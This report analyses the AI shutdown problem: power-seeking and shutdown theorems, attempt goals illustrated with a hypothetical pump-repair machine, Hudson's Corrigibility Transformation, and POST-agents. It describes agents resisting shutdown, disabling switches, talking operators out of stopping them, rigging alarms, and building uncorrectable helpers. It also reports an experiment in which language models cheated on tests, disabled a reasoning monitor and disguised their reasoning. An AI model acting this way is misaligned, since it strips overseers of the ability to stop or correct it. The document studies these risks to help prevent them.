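Nearly all the variants have a reason to avoid shutdown when only one of the 17 histories satisfies the goal, but nearly all are indifferent to shutdown when 16 do. The pump machine showed the same pattern when its goal changed from merely beginning to following the best plan.

A designer doesn't pick the successful histories at random. After an early shutdown the machine does nothing, so a goal that requires later effort will normally give that history a low value, though as-if-uninterrupted scoring can give it a high one. The theorem treats this history as one of 17, but for an attempt goal, whether the machine has a reason to avoid shutdown depends largely on the value the designer gives it.

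### From most goals to one goal

The theorems describe whole families of goals, but engineers give a machine one goal, or at least try to. Thorstad thinks this gap is serious. He imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most permuted variants of its values would favour staying on, but the agent acts on its own values, so it shuts down. He calls the variants "motivationally inert".

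Thorstad uses a human example to answer the objection that the agent was lucky to have those values, since slightly different training might have given it one of the variants. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a variant that favours robbery, but he could not easily have grown up with those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes would produce many more criminal variants without making him more likely to be a criminal.

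This seems right about a goal that somebody has already specified. With as-if-uninterrupted scoring, the pump machine loses 0.05 by disabling its switch, however many variants would favour doing so. The count could still matter when engineers aren't sure which goal a machine will end up with. But it would be a good guide only if their mistakes resembled random swaps of value, and there is no obvious reason to think they do.

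Turner and colleagues partly saw this problem. They wrote that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, which the count leaves out, but that the bad variants may still be hard to avoid. Turner and Tadepalli add a reason to worry about flexible training methods. Their theorem applies when changing a method's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, and a useful general-purpose method needs that flexibility. A procedure that always chose the same action would escape the theorem, but nobody could use it for a new task. Turner and Tadepalli describe the step from this result to real machines that take power from people as speculation.

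Designers might also expect simple goals to be more likely than complicated ones. One reader asked whether this would undo the pixel result. Another replied that the result should mostly hold, because a permuted goal is only slightly more complex than the original. He later withdrew this argument, though he still expected a weaker version to hold in practice. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since tried to connect the theorems to goals an agent could learn in training.

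Thorstad's "Dreamland" example challenges the counting itself. In it, designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep in different ways. Once there, the agent can move around freely but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the pixel example, if there were 64 histories in Dreamland and 16 outside, at least 4/5 of the variants would favour Dreamland.

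If the theorem predicts what agents will do, designers could solve the shutdown problem by building Dreamland. Thorstad finds it more plausible that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. If so, the number of states is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, and counting shutdown as only one state doesn't show that agents will avoid it. The same objection applies to the null-action calculation. Counting shutdown as one history makes physical sense, because a machine without power makes no choices, but the count still doesn't predict what agents will do.

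Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises two further objections. First, the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, so he thinks they show at most that designers need to use some judgment. Second, they treat AI systems as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate for explaining human thought. A system trained on a reward may develop much richer internal processes than a rule for maximizing that reward.

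Tarsney is more sympathetic to the theorems and tries to work out exactly how much they can predict. He considers agents with random utility functions and assumes that no outcome is more likely than another to have a given value. Even then, some pairs of options can't be ranked by power in a way that predicts what such agents will choose. An example with four possible outcomes is the choice between ruling out one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely, and raising one outcome's probability to 1/2, which leaves the other three at 1/6 each.

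An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes should rule out the bad one, because it then gets a good outcome for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should raise that outcome's probability, because it then gets what it wants with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3. So the option that random agents tend to choose depends on how easily they are satisfied. For the same reason, a machine that only has to make some effort may want quite a different sort of power from one that has to make the best possible effort.

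Tarsney also considers agents that care about their actions for non-instrumental reasons. A strong enough aversion to seeking power could outweigh any benefit, so we couldn't be certain that such an agent would seek power. But he suggests that, if we know nothing about the agent, an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, and agents might still seek power more often than not. He leaves a full treatment to future work. A designer who writes an attempt goal does know something about the agent, because the designer decides which actions the goal rewards.

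Turner has become much more cautious. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he wrote that his theorems suggested that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". In a footnote to their paper from the same year, Turner and Tadepalli warn that a trained agent need not have the goal of maximizing its reward. Reward changes a neural network during training, but the network may behave in ways that don't maximize reward in new situations.

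In May 2023, Turner added a note to the pixel example saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. His objection matters little for the pump machine, whose utility function is known by assumption. It matters more for a trained model, because rewarding the model for trying doesn't guarantee that it will have an attempt goal.

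## What the shutdown theorems demand of an attempt goal

Thorstad objected that the power-seeking theorems count goals no actual agent has. Another group of theorems avoids this objection because they concern whether an agent with given preferences would interfere with a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues proved such results for agents that maximize expected utility, and Thornley has since proved three theorems that also cover agents without a utility function. Neither paper discusses attempt goals, so this section's applications to the pump machine are original extensions.

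### The requirements for a shutdownable agent

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the goal of an agent with a shutdown button:

- The goal gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
- It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
- It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
- It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
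- Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal as well as it can.

Soares and colleagues knew of no goal that met all five requirements, and the last two conflict. An agent that makes sure everything it builds will shut down has to divert time and effort from its normal goal. They could not say how much it should devote to this. Unlimited effort would be a bad answer, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

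Some writers would shorten the list. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that only the second requirement is essential, because designers can put the others into an ordinary ranking of outcomes. Building a successor that nobody could stop would be disastrous, but so would steering an asteroid into the Earth, and the post suggests handling both dangers by making agents avoid drastic and irreversible effects. The post would also let agents sometimes prompt people to shut them down. Thorstad drops the third requirement in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* for a similar reason, since it may be good for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

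An attempt goal could help with the fourth requirement. If only the pump machine's own effort counts, the machine gains nothing from building a helper robot to repair the pump. But if the goal requires the machine to follow the plan most likely to succeed, and that plan is to build a helper, the machine has to build it. Copies are a harder case, because the designer would have to decide whether a copy's effort counts as the machine's own.

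### From a preference to interference

Thornley considers an agent that can leave its button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the probability of a press, not what happens afterwards in either case. Let P be what the agent expects if someone presses the button and U what it expects if nobody does. The probability of a press is g if the agent leaves the button alone and a lower value, f, if it tries to prevent a press.

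Leave the button alone: P with probability g, U with probability 1 − g

Try to prevent a press: P with probability f, U with probability 1 − f

Thornley's First Theorem says that an agent that prefers U to P will reliably try to prevent a press, and one that prefers P to U will reliably try to cause one. It applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available.
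- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided between prospects that it likes equally.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account.
- It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it tried to influence the button.

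The result depends mostly on the third condition. Preventing a press moves probability from P to U, so an agent that prefers U also prefers to prevent the press. The other conditions mainly ensure that nothing else about the options matters to the agent. Thorstad notes that some decision theorists reject several of these conditions as principles of rational choice. But a designer needs to know whether a useful machine could do without them, and Thornley finds it hard to see how an agent that couldn't think even one step ahead would be useful.

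Thornley's histories include the agent's actions as well as the states of the world, so the theorem can apply to goals about actions too. Suppose the pump machine only has to begin the repair, and it is waiting for the pump to cool. It prefers an afternoon with an attempt to one without, so it prefers that nobody press the shutdown button yet. The theorem implies that it will lower the chance of a press, even from 0.05 to 0.04, if it can do so without giving anything up.

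Once the machine has turned the spanner, it has no preference between U and P, so the theorem gives it no reason to interfere in either direction.

An agent that has to try as hard as possible breaks the sixth condition, but this makes matters worse. Its best plan includes disabling the switch, so it would prefer a sequence of events in which it tried to disable it over an otherwise identical one in which it didn't.

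### Why useful agents usually have a preference

The First Theorem does not apply to an agent that has no preference about whether its shutdown button is pressed. Thornley's Second Theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare if the agent's preferences are complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two prospects, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. When it is indifferent, even the slightest improvement to one prospect makes the agent prefer that one.

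People's preferences are often incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) gives the example of someone who prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either one. If he were indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, he would prefer mint with chips to pistachio, which he doesn't.

The Second Theorem keeps the first two conditions of the First Theorem and adds completeness. If an agent that meets these three conditions has no preference between X and Y, it prefers anything better than X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length, so for each short life there is at most one long life where it has no preference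 between the two. Of the 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one, the agent therefore has no preference in at most 6, and has a preference about how long it lives in at least 30.

The same count applies to attempts of different quality. The more finely a goal ranks attempts, the smaller the share of pairs, each with one interrupted and one finished attempt, that can tie. If the pump machine's goal treats all attempts alike, every interrupted attempt can tie with every finished one. If the goal distinguishes careful attempts from careless ones, at most two of the four pairs can tie. With ten grades of care, at most 10 of the 100 pairs can tie.

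These counts cover every possible pair, but at any moment the machine has to compare only being stopped now with carrying on. Scoring the average care the machine takes over the time it works makes a short careful attempt as good as a long one, but it doesn't guarantee that these two options tie. Suppose the machine has averaged 0.6 over two hours and expects to score 1 for the remaining two. Carrying on would raise its average to 0.8, so it prefers not to be stopped.

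Suppose the agent has worked perfectly so far but has a 0.10 chance of slipping later and finishing with an average of 0.9.

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.99

The machine would score 1 if someone stopped it now, so it prefers to be stopped, and by the First Theorem it will try to bring that about if it loses nothing by doing so. It would be indifferent only if it expected its final average to equal its current one. Thornley calls this kind of balance a "knife edge". The balance may not last. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is indifferent to shutdown until it wins the lottery, which gives it much more to gain by staying on.

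### Paying to influence the button

Tampering with a shutdown button usually has some drawback. The pump machine takes 15 minutes to disable its switch, which makes the repair worse. The First Theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover this machine, though it does cover one that has nothing else to do while the pump cools.

Thornley's Third Theorem allows for such drawbacks. It assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and independent of what else is available, and that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when it shuts down. It also assumes that the agent has some patience, so it sometimes accepts less now to get more later. Thornley thinks any useful agent needs some patience, because an agent without it would consider only its next action and seem to us to be flailing wildly.

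In an invented example, an agent scores 10 today and can score 10 tomorrow. Suppose it is exactly indifferent between doing so and shutting down tonight. It is patient enough to give up 1 point today for 2 more tomorrow, and to refuse 1 more today if that would cost it 2 tomorrow. The theorem then implies two further preferences:

- It prefers 9 today and 12 tomorrow to 10 today and shutdown.
- It prefers 10 today and shutdown to 11 today and 8 tomorrow.

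So the agent will give up a point today to avoid shutdown if tomorrow looks good, and give up a point today to cause shutdown if tomorrow looks bad. Even if it hadn't been indifferent at the start, it would still have at least one of these preferences.

An agent can give up a lot to avoid shutdown. Thornley's fact-finding agent prefers discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. He supposes that it doesn't care whether it shuts down at once or after one more step with no discoveries. It then prefers finding no facts at the first step and 101 at the second to finding 50 at the first and then shutting down. It would therefore use all the resources that could have found 50 facts to keep itself running. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up.

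The same reasoning applies to a machine that scores a point for every pump it tries to repair. Suppose it can work on two pumps today, or spend today organizing its tools so that it can work on five tomorrow. If it prefers to prepare, and doesn't mind an idle day before shutdown, it will also forgo working on two pumps today if that keeps it from being off tomorrow. Patience makes no difference to a machine that needs only one attempt and has already begun it.

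### An aversion to tampering

The most doubtful condition of the First Theorem is that the agent doesn't care whether it tried to influence the button. Engineers don't have to build such an agent. An attempt goal concerns what the agent does, so it could easily count only attempts that leave the button alone. The First Theorem would not apply to an agent with this goal, and a strong enough aversion to tampering would also outweigh the gains that attract a patient agent. Thorstad points out that several natural responses to Thornley reject this condition.

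Thornley thinks nobody could be confident that training an aversion to tampering had worked, though he agrees that it is a natural idea. If engineers penalized an agent each time it blocked someone's way to the shutdown button, the agent might learn only not to block people. It might still be willing to mislead them, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. Training against each of these methods too might produce a list of separate aversions instead of a general one.

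Tampering is also hard to define. Thornley notes that an agent resists shutdown if it avoids shutdown by manipulating the user, but not if it does so by satisfying the user. The pump machine might work so well that the operators never want to stop it, or it might talk them out of stopping it. Both lower the chance of interruption, but only the second should count as tampering.

Soares and colleagues also object to penalties for manipulation because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for methods that the definition of manipulation misses. They think a designer shouldn't build an agent that searches for such methods. They compare adding the penalty to putting a cooling element in a toaster that burns bread.

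An aversion might also be strong enough throughout training but too weak once the agent finds an opportunity to achieve far more than before. For the pump machine with the outcome goal, an aversion worth 0.2 would outweigh the 0.15 it gains by disabling the switch for one repair. But the machine that scores 1 for every attempt it begins over ten days would gain about 6.2 by disabling the switch, so the same aversion would be far too weak to stop it.

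Thornley's reply is most convincing for trained agents, because nobody can yet determine exactly what they have learned. Someone who wrote the pump machine's goal directly would know how strong the aversion was, and could make it override everything else. The designer could also avoid defining tampering by listing the permitted actions, such as draining the pump and replacing the seal, and giving no credit to an attempt that includes anything else. The machine would then be unable to improvise. It probably also couldn't be allowed to talk to the operators, since it could talk them out of stopping it.

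*Revisiting the shutdown problem* suggests another response, based on the difference between conditional and unconditional preferences. Thorstad's dog picks up something foul on a walk, but drops it when asked. The pump machine might likewise prefer to keep working unless asked to stop, and to stop if asked. It would then meet the requirement to shut down on request. But the First Theorem concerns the moment before any request, when the machine can still affect whether one comes. A dog that always drops things when asked might still learn to eat them out of earshot, and the machine might similarly learn to avoid being asked to stop.

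### What an attempt goal would have to give up

To escape the First Theorem, an attempt goal must make the agent care about tampering for its own sake, or leave it with no preference about whether someone presses the button. A goal of minimal trying removes that preference once the agent has begun, but then the only work the operators get is a turn of the spanner. A goal that also ranks some attempts above others has to give up one of the conditions of the Second Theorem.

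As-if-uninterrupted scoring arguably violates the condition that a preference between two prospects doesn't depend on what else is available. Suppose the machine can only tighten the pump's bolts, which has a 0.3 chance of success. If the operators stop it, it also scores 0.3, because it would otherwise have tightened the bolts. If the toolbox also contained a new seal, the machine could replace the old one, with a 0.8 chance of success. Being stopped would then score 0.8, so the machine would prefer being stopped to tightening the bolts, although neither prospect has changed. It would still have no reason to seek a stop, because replacing the seal also scores 0.8.

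The score for an interrupted attempt therefore changes with the machine's prospects and keeps the machine exactly indifferent to shutdown. One could also say that the seal makes these different histories. The condition then holds, but the machine is safe only because the prospects it must choose between always tie. Thornley puts Armstrong's method of making agents indifferent to shutdown in the same class. He thinks it shows some promise, but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

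An attempt goal could instead give up completeness. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* argues that if we judge an agent's preferences by what it will spend effort to get, the behaviour people want from an agent with a shutdown button requires incomplete preferences. In the pump example, the machine should spend effort to turn a careless finished attempt into a careful one, but none to exchange either for an interrupted attempt, or the reverse. Exact indifference can't produce this pattern, because if the careful and careless attempts both tied with the interrupted one, they would also tie with each other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences, and Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths.

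An agent with incomplete preferences might swap a careful attempt for an interrupted one, since it prefers neither, and then swap the interrupted one for a careless one, leaving it worse off than when it started. Philosophers call this a money pump, and an agent that noticed the danger might complete its preferences to avoid it. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid such losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers think this is irrational, but he points out that engineers only need it to be possible.

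Another danger, called trammelling, is that the agent might tamper with the button without changing how often people press it. Suppose half the pump machine's afternoons go well and half go badly, and the operators interrupt a quarter of all afternoons at random. If the machine blocks interruptions on good afternoons and causes them on bad ones, the totals change as follows.

| | Finishes a good attempt | Finishes a bad attempt | Interrupted |
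|---|---|---|---|
| The operators decide | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| The machine decides | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The machine finishes more good attempts and fewer bad ones, while the rate of interruption stays the same. It can therefore prefer this arrangement even if it has no preference between finished and interrupted attempts, but the operators no longer control when it stops.

In the discussion under *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley answered that resisting shutdown uses resources, so an agent could do better by using them for its task. Designers could train it to prefer not resisting for that reason, and he doesn't expect trammelling to overturn a preference that the agent already has. Another participant replied that resistance may not take resources from the task if the agent has idle time. Thornley's answer works for the pump machine while it is busy with the repair,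 but not while it is waiting for the pump to cool.

Giving up completeness or patience would also escape the Third Theorem. Suppose the machine scores the share of each afternoon that it spends trying, and it has one pump today and one tomorrow. There is a 0.25 chance that the operators will switch it off for good tonight. Disabling the switch takes up a sixteenth of today's attempt, or 0.0625. If tomorrow's attempt counts δ times as much as today's, disabling the switch gains the machine 0.25 × δ, so it leaves the switch alone if δ is below 0.25. But a machine that impatient would give up one attempt today only to gain more than four tomorrow, so it would rarely prepare for anything.

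Thornley says the question for this approach is whether people can ensure that tampering requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to. Operators could fit a switch that takes longer to disable. If disabling it took more than an hour, even a perfectly patient machine with one pump left to repair tomorrow would leave it alone. But if the machine had ten more pumps to repair on later days, and tonight was the only time the operators might switch it off, it would expect to lose 2.5 attempts by leaving the switch alone, so it would willingly spend all of today disabling it.

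## Designs that stop interruption from counting as failure

A switch that takes longer to disable deters only a machine with little to gain from disabling it. Several researchers have instead designed goals under which an agent loses nothing when people stop it. They don't call these attempt goals, but most are similar, because they judge an agent by the choice it made or by its work in the time it had, not by the final result. The comparison to attempt goals and the applications to the pump machine are this report's own.

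### The Corrigibility Transformation

The closest match is Hudson's Corrigibility Transformation, which turns almost any goal into one that scores each action as though the agent had refused updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal that people send through a dedicated channel, and shutdown counts as one.

The construction uses a quantity called Q. This is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that an agent can expect under its original goal if it takes a given action and then continues as well as it can. Hudson builds the new goal in five steps:

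1. The designer adds a second choice to every action, which is whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives meanwhile. Refusing costs nothing.
2. For each action, the system predicts Q on the assumption that the agent refuses.
3. The agent receives that prediction as its reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a bonus δ if it accepts.
4. The designer sets the agent's discount rate to 0, so it cares only about the reward for its present choice.
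5. The agent gets the reward after it has chosen an action but before it carries the action out.

Reward for action a while refusing = Q(a, refuse)

Reward for action a while accepting = Q(a, refuse) + δ

The fourth step leaves the agent with no future rewards to protect. The agent still plans ahead, because Q already includes everything the action leads to later. This step would achieve nothing on its own, since an agent rewarded with Q will disable the switch if that raises Q, as the pump machine did when its designer judged each step by the chance of a working pump at the end. The free refusal solves this. Once the agent can refuse an update without penalty, every other way of blocking updates wastes time or effort.

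Hudson's example is an off-switch game on a small grid. Like the warehouse of Leike and colleagues, it has a tile that may stop the agent and a button, off the direct route, that prevents the tile from doing so. The rewards in the table come from one of Hudson's experiments. Reaching the target is worth 32, each move multiplies that by 0.95, the tile triggers a request with probability 0.9, and δ is 8. The distances, 10 moves for the direct route and 14 for the detour, are invented.

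| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Direct route, accept | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first, refuse | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first, accept | 15.6 | 23.6 |

With the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If the designer keeps that goal but forbids refusal, the agent presses the button. With the new goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown. The size of the bonus doesn't affect which route the agent takes, because it can earn the bonus on either route.

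### What Hudson proved and tested

Hudson proved that the new goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions are the same as they would be if no update would change its goal. Until the first request arrives, the agent also pursues the original goal as well as an agent that still has it. No other corrigible goal does better by that standard.

These results assume that agents choose perfectly and that the original goal does not include its own survival as an end in itself. The performance comparisons also assume that two agents taking the same action cause the same outcomes, whatever their goals. People might well treat a correctable agent differently, but Hudson expects this to help the agent because people would be more willing to cooperate with it.

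A further theorem, by Hudson, concerns agents that operators can stop halfway through an action. If the possibility of being stopped never affects which action is best for the agent, and the agent has a rich enough choice of actions, then its reward can depend only on its situation and the action it chooses, not on what happens next. Hudson calls such goals non-consequentialist. They amount to attempt goals applied to one choice at a time. The agent fully meets such a goal once it chooses the best action, even if bad luck or an operator then prevents the intended result.

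Because the reward arrives before the action takes effect, the agent also can't raise it by tampering with its own goal or with the prediction. But if training rewards the predictor for accuracy, the predictor might steer the agent towards actions that are easy to predict. Hudson suggests making two predictors compete, so that neither gains from the choice of action.

Hudson's first experiment put two shutdown tiles on the grid, one belonging to the official channel and one unofficial, each with its own button to disable it. Agents were meant to disable only the unofficial tile and accept shutdown from the official one. Over 64 training runs, agents with the new goal accepted an official shutdown in 89% of runs, about as often as the tile sent a request. Agents with any of the four other training set-ups did so in fewer than 10%. One group could not refuse requests, but its agents pressed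 the button that blocked official requests in 62.5% of runs, and none of them shut down through the official channel.

The other comparisons are weaker evidence. One group of agents earned 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the reward for reaching the target, but accepted in only 9% of runs. Accepting was clearly the better choice, so these agents had failed to learn which choice earned more reward. All the agents had first practised routes on which they refused shutdown, and the later training may have been too short to change that habit.

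In the second experiment, agents collected fruit. An agent that picked unripe fruit under supervision usually received an update that would make it pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the new goal accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests, while standard agents accepted in about 5%. Agents that could not refuse updates kept their goal by picking unripe fruit where they were unsupervised. On the grids with the most fruit, they picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits per test, compared with 7.8 for standard agents. They also picked fewer ripe fruits. A large reward for accepting updates worked about as well as the new goal when fruit was plentiful, but acceptance fell to 74% when fruit was scarce.

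Hudson also tried the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, by changing only their instructions. Each model received 64 programming tasks whose tests it could pass only by cheating, and the instructions told it to cheat. A fourth model monitored the reasoning of the model being tested, and the code would not run if the monitor detected the plan to cheat.

| Average over three models | Goal of passing, monitor fixed | Goal of passing, monitor can be disabled | New goal, monitor can be disabled |
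|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated on the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | – | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The fall from 73.4% to 1.0% mostly shows that the models followed an explicit instruction, because the new goal was to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor". The drop in disguised reasoning is better evidence. The instructions still mentioned that disguise could help, but a model that acts as though nobody is monitoring it has no use for disguise. However, nearly all the disguise came from one model, Kimi-K2.5, which attempted it about 42% of the time when it couldn't disable the monitor.

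### What the transformation leaves in place

The transformation doesn't reduce the incentive to gain resources, and it can remove a deterrent. Suppose the operators would shut the machine down for stealing tools. That risk could deter a machine with the outcome goal, but the transformed machine ignores it because its score is calculated as if it would refuse the shutdown. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may do a lot of damage before anyone asks it to stop, and suggests adding separate methods that make agents act cautiously.

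The agent also keeps its ordinary reasons to resist any interruption that doesn't come through the official channel. This was deliberate in the first experiment, since operators don't want strangers to switch off their machines. But if that channel fails and an operator tries to unplug the machine, the theorems don't guarantee that the agent won't resist.

Another worry is that the first step gives the agent a real ability to refuse, which it could use if it learned the wrong goal in training. Designers can limit how often they allow real refusals. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same results, so the system can learn from those cases either way. The system still needs some experience of refusal, or a good model of it, to predict what would happen after a request.

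The basic version needs an extension to cover successor agents, because it gives an agent no reason to make sure that anything it builds will accept updates. The pump machine would build a helper that nobody could stop if that made the helper even slightly better at repairing pumps. Hudson therefore lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of every agent descended from it, so that building a correctable helper carries no risk. The designer then subtracts a penalty for any action that creates an uncorrectable agent. The penalty has to exceed the largest possible difference in Q between two actions, so that no gain can outweigh it.

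Hudson proved that this works if the designer has a list of the actions that create uncorrectable agents, but writing that list is the hard part. As a rough substitute for the near future, Hudson suggests listing any action that trains a neural network on an uncorrectable goal. That would omit delegating work to an existing system that has no off switch.

### Agents with no preference about how long they run

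Thornley's POST-agents avoid the problem differently. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, up to its shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

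Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because a competent agent never faces a choice between lives of fixed length. Whatever it does, it might shut down early or late, so its options differ only in how likely each length is and what it achieves in each case.

Thornley then asks what an agent would give up to change those probabilities. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference among the flavours on it. If the seller offered to bias the wheel for a dollar, you would refuse, because the change doesn't matter to you. Likewise, an agent with no preference between short and long lives will give up nothing to make either more likely. He calls this neutrality.

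In one of his examples, an agent that cares only about making paperclips can allow shutdown or spend resources on resisting it.

| Option | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of shutting down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent instead compares resisting and allowing shutdown separately for each possible lifespan. Allowing shutdown yields more paperclips whether the lifespan is short or long, so the agent allows it.

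Neutrality gives no answer when one option is better in a short life and another is better in a long one. An agent might, for instance, earn $1 for its user today or invest the effort and earn $3 tomorrow. Thornley adds further conditions under which the agent maximizes expected utility as though it could not affect when it shuts down. In simplified notation:

Score(X) = Σ w(l) × u(X, l), summed over the possible lengths l

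Here u(X, l) is the expected utility of option X in a life of length l. The weights w(l) work like probabilities, except that they stay the same whatever the agent does. Designers can set them by teaching the agent how large a gain in a short life should count as equal to a given gain in a long one. If the long life has enough weight, the agent invests.

Suppose the pump machine gives a weight of 0.25 to a stop after two hours and 0.75 to a full afternoon, and the operators would still have a very small chance of stopping it even if it disabled the switch. Leaving the switch alone scores 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, and disabling it scores 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56. The machine leaves the switch alone because disabling it would only make the repair worse. It is scored on how well it works in a run of each length, so a short run no longer counts as a failure compared with a long one.

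### Training an agent to be neutral

Ordinary reinforcement learning won't usually produce a POST-agent, because an agent that can observe its state can usually do best by always choosing the same action in that state. Thornley and his colleagues use a reward scheme called DReST to encourage random choice. The agent plays a series of games and gets less reward each time it repeats a game length. It can't observe or remember its earlier choices, so it can't take the lengths in turn.

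An invented version with two games shows why this works. The agent can make each game short or long, and earns 1 point for collecting every coin available in that length. If the second game has the same length as the first, it earns only 0.9 for that game. If the agent chooses the long game with probability p each time, its expected total is:

2 − 0.1 × (p² + (1 − p)²)

An agent that always plays the long game earns 1.9 on average. One that chooses each length half the time earns 1.95 on average, the most it can without a memory. It also has to collect the coins, because leaving some behind reduces what it earns in either length.

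*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes the two measures that Cullen and colleagues used to test agents trained this way. One of them, neutrality, is how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths.

Neutrality = −Σ P(l) × log₂ P(l)

With two lengths, choosing each equally often scores the maximum of 1, a split of 90% to 10% scores about 0.47, and always choosing the same length scores 0. The agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to lengthen the game. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, calculated separately for each length and then averaged. After DReST training, the agents came close to the maximum score on both measures. The method works for small agents in simple games, but in these tests the agents never had to give up a plan in the real world.

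Thorstad objects that a neutral agent can collect far fewer coins than a standard agent and still get the same usefulness score. Suppose a game lasts two steps, with one coin within reach, unless the agent presses a button that extends it to five steps and puts two coins within reach. A standard agent always presses the button and collects 2 coins. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5, yet both have a usefulness score of 1. If the longer game offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average only 50.5. Thorstad compares this way of scoring to a man's argument that he should not pay his taxes because he would be richer without paying, whether or not he went to jail. That argument leaves out the effect of not paying on his chance of going to jail.

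Thornley anticipated this kind of comparison. The tax dodger reasons badly because he would rather be free and poorer than in jail and richer, but a POST-agent has no preference between long and short lives. This answers the charge that the agent is confused, but it doesn't help a user who wanted the 100 coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness. The loss seems acceptable when the operators decide how long the agent runs. It matters more if the agent should sometimes ask for extra time. A neutral pump machine that needed another hour to finish would not spend even a minute asking for that hour if the operators would otherwise shut it down.

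### Where neutral agents go wrong

POST allows an agent to have almost any preferences between lives of the same length, including a preference for as many paperclips as possible. So it does nothing to reduce the incentive to acquire resources, and it can make an agent more reckless about how it gets them. Thornley gives the example of an agent that can work for $1 or steal $2 for its user. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. If it survives, it adds another $100 either way. Working yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3, but the neutral agent steals because it ends up with a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early.

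Thornley accepts that this is a drawback, but replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to care about not stealing. That is reasonable if the first theft does limited harm, but less reassuring if an agent could do something irreversible before anyone stopped it.

In a related objection, Hudson argues that a POST-agent treats a very small chance of outliving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. The agent might carry on with a plan that is useful only if the command fails, even though the command will almost certainly work. Designers could make the agent give less weight to long lifespans, but it would then neglect long-term work even when nobody planned to stop it.

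For neutrality to protect the off switch, resisting shutdown must also make things worse for the agent for some possible lifespan and better for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resistance takes time and energy. One exception is an agent that blocks shutdown by accident, for instance by building its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button. Several independent off switches would make that unlikely.

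A stranger exception arises when an agent that resists shutdown and survives takes its survival as evidence that it is powerful. It might then expect to make 10 more paperclips instead of 2. Resisting looks better given a long life, so neutrality no longer rules it out. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist as little as it could, which in his example raises its chance of surviving only from 0.1 to 0.1001.

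The alarm that brings the operators whenever a repair is going badly is a harder case. The Corrigibility Transformation gives the pump machine no reason to rig it, but a POST-agent has one. If the agent rigs the alarm, the probability it assigns to a working pump in a full-length afternoon rises from 0.80 to 1. An afternoon that ends early is worth 0 whether or not it rigs the alarm. With the same weights as before, rigging the alarm scores 0.75 and leaving it alone scores 0.60.

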